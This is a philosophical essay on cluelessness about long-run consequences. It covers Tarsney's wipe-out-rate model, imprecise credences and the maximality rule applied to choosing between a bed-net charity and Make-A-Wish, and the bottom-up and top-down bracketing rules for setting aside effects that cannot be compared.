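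Friederich also offers an explanation of why so many effects seem balanced. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the surrounding conditions would break it. Pressing a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so that link is fairly insensitive. The link between the old lady's crossing and the birth of a particular child holds only because countless other things happen exactly as they do, so singling out the crossing as the cause would be arbitrary.

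An outcome's sensitivity to small changes can support roughly even odds without any appeal to ignorance. On a roulette wheel, a slightly harder push turns red into black, so almost any smooth spread of pushes makes the two colours about equally likely. In Friederich's example, by contrast, Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. Whether she reaches the harbour depends on which road she takes, and small changes in circumstances don't affect which road leads there. If she should regard the roads as equally promising, it is only because she knows nothing to distinguish them. The conception of distant strangers is much more like roulette, so leaving it out seems safer than the general dispute about indifference would suggest. However, the roulette comparison supports only nearly even odds, not exactly even ones.

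In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails altogether. Old ladies may tell their grandchildren about kind strangers to encourage them to help others. The children may grow up more charitable, which may make them more sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Greaves treats the long-run effects of that movement's donations as a complex case. Yim expects that research would find systematic effects of this kind for most acts that affect other people, and that at least one link in each chain would be complex.

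Yim's story has no equally plausible opposite. Seeing a stranger help an old lady could make children less inclined to help, but this is much less likely. The same problem can affect cases that seem purely random. If a couple put off trying for a child by a day, the delay can change their chance of conceiving at all that month, as well as which child they have, because an egg can be fertile for as little as 12 hours.

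This shows that one act can have both simple and complex effects, but I don't think it shows that simple cluelessness never occurs. Helping the old lady cross changes the timing of traffic, and nobody has reason to think the resulting births will favour helping or walking on. It may also teach her grandchildren something about kindness, and there are reasons to expect a particular result from that. The argument from balance justifies leaving out the effect on traffic but not the effect on the grandchildren, even though both are remote and hard to trace.

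### Differences that later events may wipe out

Some people act to cause lasting changes whose direction they can predict. Someone who helps a country adopt a better constitution expects the country to be better governed for as long as the constitution survives. Such effects don't balance out in expectation, but their expected value can still fade, even though an act's actual effects on people's identities keep growing.

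Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how an intervention's effects can fade. The intervention is meant to put the world into a better state that tends to persist, when it would otherwise have remained in a worse one. Two kinds of later event, which Tarsney calls "nullifying events", can make the intervention irrelevant. If the intervention helped a country adopt a constitution, for example, a coup might overturn it, or the country might have later adopted the same constitution without help. After the first nullifying event of either kind, the state of the world no longer depends, in expectation, on whether the intervention succeeded.

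Suppose these events occur at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability that none has occurred by year t is e^(−rt). If the change is worth v in every year that it lasts, its expected total value is

∫₀^∞ v e^(−rt) dt = v/r

and the share of this total that comes after year H is e^(−rH). A planner who stops counting after 50 years therefore misses 61% of the expected total if the rate is 1% a year, and only 0.7% if it is 10%.

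| Wipe-out rate per year | Share of value after 50 years | Years until 99% of the value has accrued |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 46 |
| 1% | 61% | 461 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 4,605 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 46,052 |

A planner who misses most of the value can still rank the options correctly. If two reforms have the same wipe-out rate and constant yearly benefits, a 50-year cut removes the same percentage from each, and the better reform still ranks first. The cut is more likely to produce the wrong ranking when one option's benefits come early. Suppose A brings a single benefit of 45 this year, and B brings 1 a year for as long as it lasts. At a wipe-out rate of 1%, B is worth 100 in total but only 39 over the first 50 years, so the planner would wrongly choose A. At 10%, B is worth only 10 in total, and A is better with or without the cut.

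The shares in the table are right only if the yearly benefit is constant. In Tarsney's second model, humanity spreads to other stars, so the value at stake each year grows roughly with the cube of time. If the benefit grows this way from the start, a 50-year cutoff misses 26% of the expected total at a rate of 10% and 99.8% at a rate of 1%. The total is still finite for any constant rate above zero, because exponential decline eventually overtakes cubic growth.

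### How quickly do differences disappear?

Nobody has measured these rates over centuries. The best-known estimates concern human extinction, which is Tarsney's main example. The most pessimistic published figure he knows of comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century, or an extinction risk of about 0.69% a year if spread evenly. In an informal survey of 19 participants at a 2008 workshop, the median estimate was a 19% chance by 2100, or about 0.23% a year. Other estimates generally imply at least 0.01% a year. At annual rates between 0.01% and 0.69%, ignoring effects after 50 years would leave out between 71% and 99.5% of the expected value of a constant benefit from survival.

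These figures are judgements about present dangers, but Tarsney needs a rate for the distant future, since he starts counting 1,000 years from now. A civilisation that has survived that long may be fairly safe, especially if it has spread to other planets. But people a century ago could not have imagined most of the dangers that now worry experts, and new technology may keep adding to them. Tarsney also has to allow for events that would bring about a civilisation even if humanity had died out, such as the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth. He thinks these happen less than once in a million years. He tentatively suggests that the combined rate is below 1% a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that they would hardly matter over 100 trillion years.

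Much less is known about the changes that most donors and governments try to make. Tarsney suggests that reforms of institutions or values may have a significantly higher wipe-out rate than the prevention of extinction, because people can undo them fairly easily or achieve them later anyway. He gives no figure. Estimating one would require knowing how long similar reforms lasted and how soon comparable places without them adopted their own. The second matters because a law that survives for 200 years makes only a ten-year difference if the country would otherwise have passed it ten years later.

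Studies of forecasting confirm that accuracy falls as people look further ahead, but they provide little evidence about the far future. Tarsney knows of no substantial collection of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead.

Sometimes a rough estimate of the wipe-out rate is enough. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health, which he values at 10,000 healthy years of life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He deliberately assumes that the second option makes humanity only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ more likely to survive the next thousand years. If people then stay on Earth, survival is worth six billion healthy years annually, and the wipe-out rate is 1% a year, everything after year 1,000 adds about four healthy days to the expected value of the spending, which is too little to affect the comparison. On these assumptions, the distant future would outweigh the public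 health programme only if the rate were below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. But if the money reduces the risk by one in ten billion and the future population enjoys a hundred times as much welfare, the distant future outweighs the programme at any rate below 0.6% a year.

Where the rate does matter, using a best guess can be badly misleading. Suppose a planner thinks a reform's wipe-out rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If she uses the average of 5.5%, she will conclude that ignoring effects after year 50 misses 6% of the expected value, when it actually misses 55%. The reform is worth 100 in total at the low rate, with 61 of that coming after year 50, but only 10 at the high rate, with almost none coming after year 50. Nearly all of the expected value after year 50 therefore comes from the possibility that the rate is low. Tarsney makes the related point that the longer the reform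 keeps making a difference, the less risk the planner should assign to each further year. If it is still making a difference after 50 years, she should be almost 99% confident that the rate is 1%.

Even a very small credence in a low wipe-out rate can matter if the stakes grow. Tarsney suggests giving at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to the settlement of other stars and, if that happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to a wipe-out rate of no more than one in a million a year. Together these have a probability of at least one in a million, which is enough to make the spending on extinction risk worth about 47 times as much as the public health programme, even with his very low estimate of what the money achieves. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such small probabilities decide, but someone who maximises expected value can't ignore them just because her best guess is that the effects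 will disappear much sooner.

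## Effects with serious reasons on both sides

A donor can use a wipe-out rate to work out how long a change is likely to matter, but not whether the change is an improvement. Malaria nets keep children alive, which may alter the size of a country's population for generations. Researchers disagree about whether the population ends up larger, and about whether a larger population would be good.

Greaves calls ignorance of this kind complex cluelessness. It affects a choice between acts A and B when three conditions hold:

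- There are some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's.
- There are also some reasons to think that B's would systematically tend to be substantially better than A's.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

The effects of nets on population are "unforeseeable" in the sense that a donor can't foresee which act they favour overall, though she can foresee that they may occur.

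### What nets might do to a country

Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Mogensen (2019) reviews studies of this effect in *Maximal cluelessness*. Many find that the fall in births offsets the lives saved, but others find that births fall by less than child deaths, which would mean the population grows. The studies range from comparisons between countries to quasi-experiments, each with its own weaknesses, and Mogensen finds it difficult to draw firm conclusions from them.

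A donor who knew the effect on population would still have to decide whether it was good or bad. More people put more strain on wildlife, and in 2007 a British parliamentary group warned that rapid population growth could stop the poorest countries from meeting their development goals. But larger populations have historically produced more inventions, and some philosophers argue that it is good in itself for more people to exist if their lives are worth living.

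Nets may also affect politics. Greaves cites a 2015 article in which Emily Clough worried that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments may do less to provide good care and citizens may stop demanding it. But the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, usually relies on government agencies to help distribute them, and the experience might make those agencies more capable.

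### Why the reasons do not cancel

The argument from balance assumes that a story about the two acts' remote effects stays equally plausible when the acts are swapped. This assumption fails for nets. Handing out nets could plausibly increase the population by keeping children alive, but withholding them could not plausibly do so. The argument on the other side is about how many children parents choose to have, and it rests on different evidence. Greaves concludes that no remotely plausible principle of indifference applies here. People don't have to give a claim and its denial equal credence whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

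Even equal credence in the good and bad possibilities wouldn't make the omitted effects cancel out. If a donor thinks the omitted effects of nets are equally likely to be worth +30 or −50, those effects contribute −10 to the expected value. They would cancel only if the possibilities also matched in size, and there is no reason to expect the benefits of more inventions to be exactly as large as the harms of more crowding.

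### Could research settle the question?

Friederich thinks Greaves's worry about nets can largely be answered, because people can study systematic effects. GiveWell has looked into whether net distributions make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. As for population, Friederich points out that writers such as William Vogt in 1948 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968 expected growth to end in disaster, but life expectancy has since risen and child mortality has fallen.

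This is a good answer to worries about what nets do over a few decades. It is much weaker for later effects, because the record since 1948 contains little information about what a larger population does over five centuries. Someone who thinks most of the value at stake is that far in the future will still have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

Friederich then argues that working directly on the distant future doesn't avoid the difficulty. Research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might help people limit global warming, but it might also make governments less willing to cut emissions. Researchers can check a charity's past record for side effects, whereas even a small trial of this technology could itself weaken the resolve to cut emissions.

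### Using a range of probabilities

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. When the economist Daniel Ellsberg and later researchers asked people about this example, many preferred betting on red to betting on black, and also preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black makes both preferences correct, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

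One response is to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single function. Each function assigns a precise probability to every possibility, and the set contains all the functions the person does not rule out. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise credences. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using them when evidence is poor. The first is that any exact probability would be arbitrary and misdescribe how uncertain people are. The second is that a wide range of probabilities is compatible with what people know.

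Someone with imprecise credences can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value, because an option's expected value may differ between the probability functions in their set. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other available option has a higher expected value on every function in the set. If the set contains only one function, the rule is the same as maximising expected value.

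### The donation case

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that saving a young child's life with nets cost about $4,500. If only these effects count, the Against Malaria Foundation is clearly the better choice.

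Kollin and colleagues turn this into a small model. The malaria donation is worth 10 to a child it saves, and the wish donation is worth 1 to a child whose wish it grants. Whichever the donor picks, the future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The probability of depletion is 0.3 after the wish donation, so its expected value is

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

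After the malaria donation, the probability of depletion could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, because the population may grow. If we call it p, the expected value is

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

| Probability of depletion after the malaria donation | Malaria charity | Wish charity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.36 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 6 |
| 0.8 | −60 | 6 |

The malaria charity does better if p is below 0.36 and worse if p is above it. Neither charity is ahead on every function, so maximality permits both. The malaria charity leads by 9 on the effects for the two children, but each percentage point of extra risk reduces that lead by 1.5, so six points eliminate it.

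The numbers are invented and unfavorable to the malaria charity, since in this model saving a child can make depletion more likely but never less likely. Kollin and colleagues care more about how an easy comparison becomes hard once the donor includes an effect she knows little about.

The example depends on the possibility that the two donations lead to different probabilities of depletion. Suppose instead that p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 but was always the same for both donations. The malaria charity's value would still range from −60 to 15, and the wish charity's from −69 to 6. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the malaria charity would be ahead by 9 on every function, so maximality would require the donor to choose it. Overlapping ranges alone therefore do not show that a donor is clueless about which option is better.

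### Why a small improvement may not settle it

If two options are exactly equally good, any improvement to one makes it the better choice. Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old philosophical example, starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. An extra mouthful of hay in one pile would have given it a reason to choose that pile.

Doubling the value of the wish from 1 to 2 doesn't do the same for the donor. The wish charity's expected value rises from 6 to 7, which is still between −60 and 15, so maximality still permits both donations. Only the value of p at which the ranking flips changes, from 0.36 to about 0.353. The wish charity would win on every function only if the wish were worth more than 10, and the malaria charity only if saving the child were worth more than 76.

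The improvement does count against the original version of the option. If the donor can choose between the malaria charity, a wish worth 1 and a wish worth 2, maximality rules out the wish worth 1, because the other wish is better by 1 on every function. The donor also can't regard the malaria charity as exactly as good as each wish, because the two wishes would then have to be equally good.

### What happens to charity rankings

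Mogensen argues that the real comparison has the same structure. Nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects over centuries and millennia, and very small changes in probability can decide which has the higher expected value. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, changing the risk by one in ten quadrillion matters as much as saving one child. Since nobody can say whether nets raise or lower the risk by that much, Mogensen thinks a reasonable person's set will include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If maximality is the correct rule, someone who wants only to do the most good is permitted to give to either charity.

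He expects the same result for comparisons between Make-A-Wish and GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that maximality would require people to choose projects that aim to prevent extinction, since there is little evidence that they work. Cost-effectiveness rankings of charities would still be accurate about the effects they count, but an impartial donor would no longer have to follow them.

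According to Greaves, worries about cluelessness lead some people to give nothing and others to give less. Mogensen's argument doesn't show that either response is better than giving generously. If giving has the higher expected value on some probability functions and not giving has the higher expected value on others, maximality permits both.

Mogensen's argument depends heavily on which functions belong in the set, because it needs only one function that favours Make-A-Wish. He admits that he can't prove there must be one, and appeals to intuition instead. The philosopher Roger White suggested that a person's credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample. In it, someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing heads could be anything, yet their credence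 in heads should be exactly 1/2. A donor therefore can't conclude that her credences should be spread out just because the true chances might be almost anything.

### Insisting on a best estimate

Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person has one precise probability for everything. A donor who thinks hard about depletion will arrive at some estimate and should then choose the charity with the higher expected value. That is the malaria charity if the estimate is 0.32, and the wish charity if it is 0.55, the middle of the range. On this view, people with the same evidence may disagree, but no individual donor is clueless in any special sense.

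Critics find this arbitrary. A donor who settles on 0.35 gives to the malaria charity and one who settles on 0.37 gives to the wish charity, although neither could explain why her number is better. A Bayesian can answer that the charities' expected values differ by only 1.5 at either estimate, so neither donor would expect to lose much by choosing the other charity. The choice between 0.3 and 0.8 is harder to defend because much more is at stake.

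But imprecise credences have arbitrary limits too. If the donor's range started at 0.37 instead of 0.3, the malaria charity would have the lower expected value on every function, and maximality would forbid the donation. People who can't justify an exact probability will probably also struggle to justify the exact ends of a range. Mogensen mentions that functions could belong to the set by degrees, which would avoid a sharp boundary but leave the donor with more numbers to choose.

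Everyday decisions may lend the Bayesian view some support. Greaves points out that people face reasons on both sides, with no standard way of weighing them, when they choose a degree, consider having children or think about giving up caffeine. Most use their judgement and don't feel paralysed. Greaves accepts that the Bayesian view may be correct, though she suspects that something deeper is going on when donors feel clueless. People might also stay calm about everyday choices just because they rarely think about how, for example, their choice of degree will affect the next thousand years.

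### Relying on general tendencies

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues that Lenman was too pessimistic about consequences because he overlooked what statistics can reveal about patterns. People can predict the average of many die rolls and the difference between summer and winter, even though they can't predict a single roll or the weather on a particular day next year. In Shiller's summary of the argument (*Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*), people can know something about the typical consequences of a type of act even if a single act has huge and unpredictable ones. Burch-Brown recommends strategies based on patterns of action that tend to turn out well. These might be rules to follow, character traits to develop, or direct attempts to maximise expected value.

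Applied to nets, this would mean asking what usually happens when fewer children die. A donor might treat better health, more schooling and higher incomes as signs that a society's long-run prospects are improving, because healthy and educated people are generally better at solving whatever problems come up. In the donation case, she wouldn't need a precise probability of depletion. If the general record convinced her that p was below 0.36, the malaria charity would be the better choice on every remaining function.

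However, the law of large numbers, the theorem behind predictions about averages, implies only that the average of many similar and independent outcomes settles near its true value. People have to observe outcomes to learn that value, and nobody has observed the effects of saving children's lives over a thousand years. Burch-Brown also acknowledges assuming that the events behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution, and notes that people dispute when this is reasonable. Dice satisfy this assumption, but human history has happened only once. General tendencies therefore seem a good basis for expecting nets to help a country over several decades, but a much poorer one for ruling out every function on which the later effects are bad.

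### Is maximality too weak?

Other critics accept imprecise credences but think maximality permits too much. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone is offered two bets, one after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But if her credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 and the second's from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits her to decline each bet, so she may end up with nothing. Someone with a precise credence would never decline both, because the first bet is favourable at any credence below 0.6 and the second at any credence above 0.4. Defenders of maximality can reply that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice in it is permissible,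 but they then need a further rule for the series.

Maximality can also permit an option that is not the best on any function. Suppose a donor's set contains two functions. Nets are worth 12 on the first and −8 on the second, where population growth does great harm. A family-planning charity is worth −8 on the first and 12 on the second, and the wish charity is worth 1 on both. Neither alternative beats the wish charity on both functions, so maximality permits it. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, forbids the wish charity because it requires an option to be best on at least one function. If the donor can split her money equally between nets and family planning, and the effects are proportional to the amounts, the split is worth 2 on both functions, so even maximality forbids the wish charity. But Mogensen isn't sure that a family-planning charity with such reliable effects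 exists.

The liberal rule has its own problems. It forbids the common pattern of bets on Ellsberg's urn, which many people consider reasonable. It also makes no difference when there are only two options, so it would still permit both donations in the case with 6 and −60 to 15. A rule that compares each option's lowest expected value would settle that case, because 6 is higher than −60, but it treats the most pessimistic estimate as if it were true. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He concludes only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, and he is inclined to believe that the usual charity rankings are correct.

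Greaves objects for a different reason: maximality makes cluelessness look too much like the donkey's predicament. If both options are permissible, the donor can pick one at random and stop worrying, so maximality doesn't explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable. Greaves finds it more promising to say that which options are permissible is indeterminate. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, also doubts that imprecise credences convey how serious the problem is for people who have no idea what to do.

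Kollin and colleagues answer the charge of permissiveness by arguing that people shouldn't reject an accurate description of their beliefs because they dislike the choices it leads to. If neither donation is better than the other, a rule that forbade one of them would create a difference where there is none. This seems right if every consequence has to count. But Kollin and colleagues then recover a preference for the malaria charity by bracketing, or setting aside the consequences they can't compare.

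## Rules for setting aside what cannot be compared

People who ignore distant effects usually do so out of habit, but Kollin and colleagues propose two explicit rules for it. The rules are for people whose imprecise credences don't settle which option has the higher total expected value. They are an alternative to maximising total expected value, not a quick way of estimating it.

Both rules divide the value of an outcome among beneficiaries, which can be people, episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. For any group of beneficiaries, the chooser asks which option has the higher expected value for that group alone. The comparison is determinate if one option does at least as well as the other on every probability function in her set, and indeterminate if each option does better than the other on some of those functions.

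Under the bottom-up rule, the decision-maker drops each beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate, adds up the expected value for the remaining beneficiaries, and ranks the options by that sum. If the functions disagree about which sum is larger, she has no ranking.

Under the top-down rule, the decision-maker looks for groups, instead of individuals, for which the comparison between two options is determinate. She keeps only the groups that aren't part of a larger such group. Option A ranks above B if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. If A is better for some groups and B is better for others, she has no ranking, and either option is permissible.

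### Nets or wishes

The donation case has three beneficiaries: the child whom bed nets would save, the sick child who would get a wish, and future people. Kollin and colleagues treat the comparison for future people as indeterminate, so the bottom-up rule drops future people and the malaria charity comes out ahead by 10 to 1. The top-down rule gives the same answer, because the two children are the largest group for which the comparison is determinate.

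However, neither rule gives this verdict with the published numbers. The malaria donation can raise the risk of depletion but never lower it, so future people do at least as well under the wish donation on every function, and better on most. That comparison is determinate by the paper's definition, so the bottom-up rule requires counting future people. The malaria charity's total lead then ranges from +9 to −66, so the rule does not rank the two charities. The top-down rule does not rank them either, because the malaria charity does better for the two children taken together, while the wish charity does better for the sick child and future people taken together.

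The example is easy to repair by supposing that the malaria donation could also lower the risk, from 0.3 to 0.2. Future people might then gain up to 15 or lose up to 75, and both rules drop them. The slip still matters, because bracketing sets aside effects whose direction is unknown, but not effects whose direction is known and whose size is unclear. A donor who is sure that nets put some strain on resources, but can't say how much, has to keep that strain in the comparison.

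The same goes for animals. A child who survives will probably eat meat for decades, and some of the animals will suffer on farms. Suppose a donor choosing between buying nets and keeping her money puts the benefit to the child at 10 and the harm to these animals somewhere between 2 and 30. The overall effect then lies between +8 and −20, so neither rule requires her to buy the nets.

### When dropping people one at a time goes wrong

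Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up rule because of the following case. Each cell lists what three people receive.

| Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| b | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

The choice doesn't affect which state occurs, and the chooser has no idea how likely each state is, so her set includes every probability q between 0 and 1 for the first state. Person 1 is better off with a for every value of q. Person 2 can expect 10q from a and 20(1 − q) from b, so a is better for her only if q is above 2/3. For person 3, a is better only if q is below 1/3.

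The bottom-up rule drops persons 2 and 3, leaving only person 1, so it picks a. But b produces 9 more in total in every state. The rule therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that does worse than another in every state.

Persons 2 and 3 face opposite uncertainties, so together they are certain to get 10 from a and 20 from b. But someone applying the bottom-up rule never considers them together.

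The rule still fails in some cases if it is patched to follow total expected value whenever that comparison is determinate and to drop people only when it isn't. The patch fixes the case above, but not one with a fourth person who might gain or lose 100 for reasons unconnected with the two states. The total is then indeterminate, so the patched rule drops persons 2, 3 and 4 and picks option a again, even though option b is still better by 9 for the first three people taken together.

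The top-down rule selects b in both versions. With three people, the comparison for the whole group is determinate and favors b. With four, the rule drops only the fourth person, and the comparison for the other three still favors b. More generally, the rule agrees with total expected value whenever every function gives the same option the higher total.

The top-down rule gives up another attractive principle, which Kollin and colleagues call monotonicity. If an option ranks at least as high for each of two separate groups, monotonicity requires it to rank at least as high for both groups combined. Suppose we add person 4, who, like person 1, gets 1 from a and nothing from b. One agency looks after persons 1 and 2, and another looks after persons 3 and 4. Under the top-down rule, each agency drops the person whose prospects are unclear and chooses a. If the agencies merge, they have to choose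 b, which gives the four people 20 instead of 12.

Kollin and colleagues accept this because persons 2 and 3 together provide a strong reason for b that neither provides alone. That seems right, but it means that what a government should do under the rule can depend on how it divides responsibility among its departments.

### Indeterminate reasons and balanced ones

In 2024, the philosopher Brian Hedden criticised a principle he calls Super-Strong Pareto. According to this principle, option A is better overall than option B if A is better for somebody and B isn't determinately better for anybody. The bottom-up rule satisfies the principle, and Kollin and colleagues accept that Hedden's objection also applies to the top-down rule.

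Hedden objects that indeterminate reasons are not evenly balanced, so an extra reason need not settle the choice as it would in a tie. Doubling the value of the wish, for example, didn't settle the choice between the two charities. In the repaired donation case, the donor's set includes functions on which nets do up to 75 units of harm to future people, and a lead of 9 for the two children doesn't outweigh that harm.

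Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that reasons combine like weights on a scale. On the bottom-up rule, a person for whom the comparison is indeterminate provides no reason for either option. They admit that they still need to justify this, and they do so by arguing that bracketing handles cases of cluelessness in line with common sense. This support is rather thin, because anyone who doesn't already believe that the donor should choose nets has little reason to accept a rule designed to recommend them.

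*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in an essay competition on cluelessness, offers a better argument, based on what each person could object to. In the three-person case, person 1 could complain if the chooser picked b. Persons 2 and 3 couldn't complain about either choice, given what the chooser believes, because neither option is determinately better for them. If altruism is a response to individuals, the chooser should pick a, because only b would give anyone grounds for complaint. On this view, the bottom-up rule is correct and statewise dominance is not always a requirement.

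*Impartial Partially* supports this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which there are infinitely many people, with exactly one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everybody's welfare rises by 100, everybody is much better off, but there is still one person at every level. Comparing people one by one reveals an improvement that adding up or listing welfare levels would miss.

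The infinite line shows that it can matter who gets what. But everybody in it is certain to gain, whereas in the three-person case picking a is certain to leave somebody 20 worse off. That is person 3 in the first state and person 2 in the second. The other two people gain only 10 and 1. The chooser doesn't know who will have the largest complaint against her, but she knows that somebody will, and that seems enough reason to pick b.

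Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, has a different doubt. He still cares about the effects he has set aside, so he questions whether a verdict reached by bracketing should feel as urgent as one reached by ordinary expected value. Impartial Partially answers that the same doubt would apply to ordinary expected-value verdicts. Suppose that saving a life has exactly even chances of later producing an enormous benefit or an equally enormous harm. Most people who maximise expected value would save the life without hesitating, even though the later effects will turn out to be either very good or very bad.

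The two situations differ, however. When the odds are exactly even, a person's beliefs imply that saving the life is better in expectation, but when the comparison is indeterminate, some of the functions she accepts imply that saving it is worse, perhaps much worse.

DiGiovanni has also used bracketing to choose between moral theories. Someone might mainly believe a theory that leaves her clueless even about whether kicking a puppy is wrong, and give a little weight to following her conscience. He suggests she should let her conscience decide, because a theory that gives no verdict provides no objection to either choice. According to Impartial Partially, there is no reason to treat a theory this way and a person differently.

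### Rankings that go round in a circle

Both rules can rank three options in a circle. This example from Kollin and colleagues involves two people, and the probability of the first state could again be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| b | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| c | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

The chooser can't tell whether a or b is better for person 2, so only person 1 counts, and a beats b by 1. In the same way, b beats c by 1. But c is determinately better than a for person 2, by between 8 and 10, so both people count and c beats a by between 6 and 8. The rankings form a circle because each comparison can leave out different people.

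Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Kollin and colleagues avoid this objection by treating their rankings as claims about what to choose, not about which outcome is better.

They must then explain how to choose from all three options, since each loses to another. They suggest a rule from voting theory, under which an option is impermissible only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. By this test, all three are permissible. If the options also include a slightly worse version of option a, the rule excludes that version.

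Top-down bracketing combined with the voting rule permits too much. Option c has a total value of 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, while a has only 4 and 12. Applying maximality directly to total expected value would exclude a, because c is better on every function. The combined rule permits a, even though avoiding dominated choices was the main reason for preferring the top-down rule.

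Circular rankings can also cause trouble over a series of choices, in what philosophers call a value pump. Suppose the chooser starts with a. She may swap it for spoiled a, which is slightly worse for both people. If she refuses, she may swap a for b, and if she refuses that too, she may swap a for c. She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take c instead of a. The middle step is therefore a choice between b and c, and she would take b. That makes the first step a choice between spoiled a and b. Spoiled a beats b for the same reason that a does, so she accepts it, although she could have kept a by refusing every swap.

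Kollin and colleagues respond with a rule for choices over time, adapted from what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice. The chooser compares whole plans, in two stages:

1. She rules out any plan that would, at some step, have her pass up a determinately better one that is still open to her. "Better" here refers to total expected value, with nobody left out, and the better plan must not itself have been ruled out.
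2. She uses top-down bracketing to choose among the plans that remain.

In the value pump, she rules out keeping *a* to the end, because *c* would be better by at least 6. She rules out the spoiled version for the same reason. That leaves *b* and *c*, and bracketing favours *b*. The same procedure also rules out *a* in a single choice among *a*, *b* and *c*, which fixes the problem with the voting rule.

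The plan requires her to turn down spoiled a and end up with b, even though top-down bracketing ranks spoiled a above b. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think a determinate difference in total expected value should take priority over bracketing.

They are less confident about choices in which the chooser can learn something. A donor might be able to fund a study of whether nets strain resources, and the answer could let the donor include future people in the comparison again. The rule may not recommend the study even when it is clearly worth doing. This is a serious gap, since some effects are unclear only because nobody has paid to investigate them.

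### Persons, moments or regions

The verdict can depend on what counts as a beneficiary. Suppose a donor is choosing between option A, which saves a child, and option B, which doesn't. Being saved is worth 10 to the child. The choice also changes when later couples conceive. If the donor picks A, a woman named Ana may live in a particular house in 2300, and if the donor picks B, a man named Ben may live there instead. Either life would be worth 50. The chance that Ana exists under A and the chance that Ben exists under B could each be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the two may differ.

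If the beneficiaries are people, and never existing counts as 0, then A is determinately better for Ana and B is determinately better for Ben, each by between 10 and 40. Both count under the bottom-up rule, so A's total lead lies between −20 and +40 and the rule doesn't rank the options. The top-down rule doesn't rank them either, because A is better for the child and Ana taken together, while B is better for the child and Ben taken together. If the beneficiaries are regions of space and time, the chooser can't tell which option is better for the house in 2300, so she leaves the house out, and A ranks higher because it saves the child.

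Almost every choice affects who will be born, so the real future contains vast numbers of people like Ana and Ben. Dividing value by persons could therefore make bracketing useless in practice. Dividing it by regions gives the answer most people want, but it is hard to see why regions should matter morally, since people care about Ana and Ben rather than the house.

The size of the regions also matters. If a single region includes both the child's home today and the house in 2300, the comparison for that region ranges from −20 to +40, and the chooser has to set aside the effect on the child along with the effect on the house. This is why Kollin and colleagues ask for a division into sufficiently small regions.

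Another approach is to say that Ana has no level of welfare if she never exists, so nobody can compare the options for her. The chooser could then set aside both Ana and Ben. But she would also have to set aside somebody who would exist only under A and suffer terribly, which is difficult to accept. Christopher Meacham has proposed matching people across possible worlds according to their role in moral reasoning. A chooser who matched Ana with Ben could treat them as one beneficiary, but she would need a principled way to decide who matches whom. Impartial Partially leaves these questions to theories of population ethics, but suggests that creating one person with welfare of 10 might be no better than creating a different person with welfare of 5.

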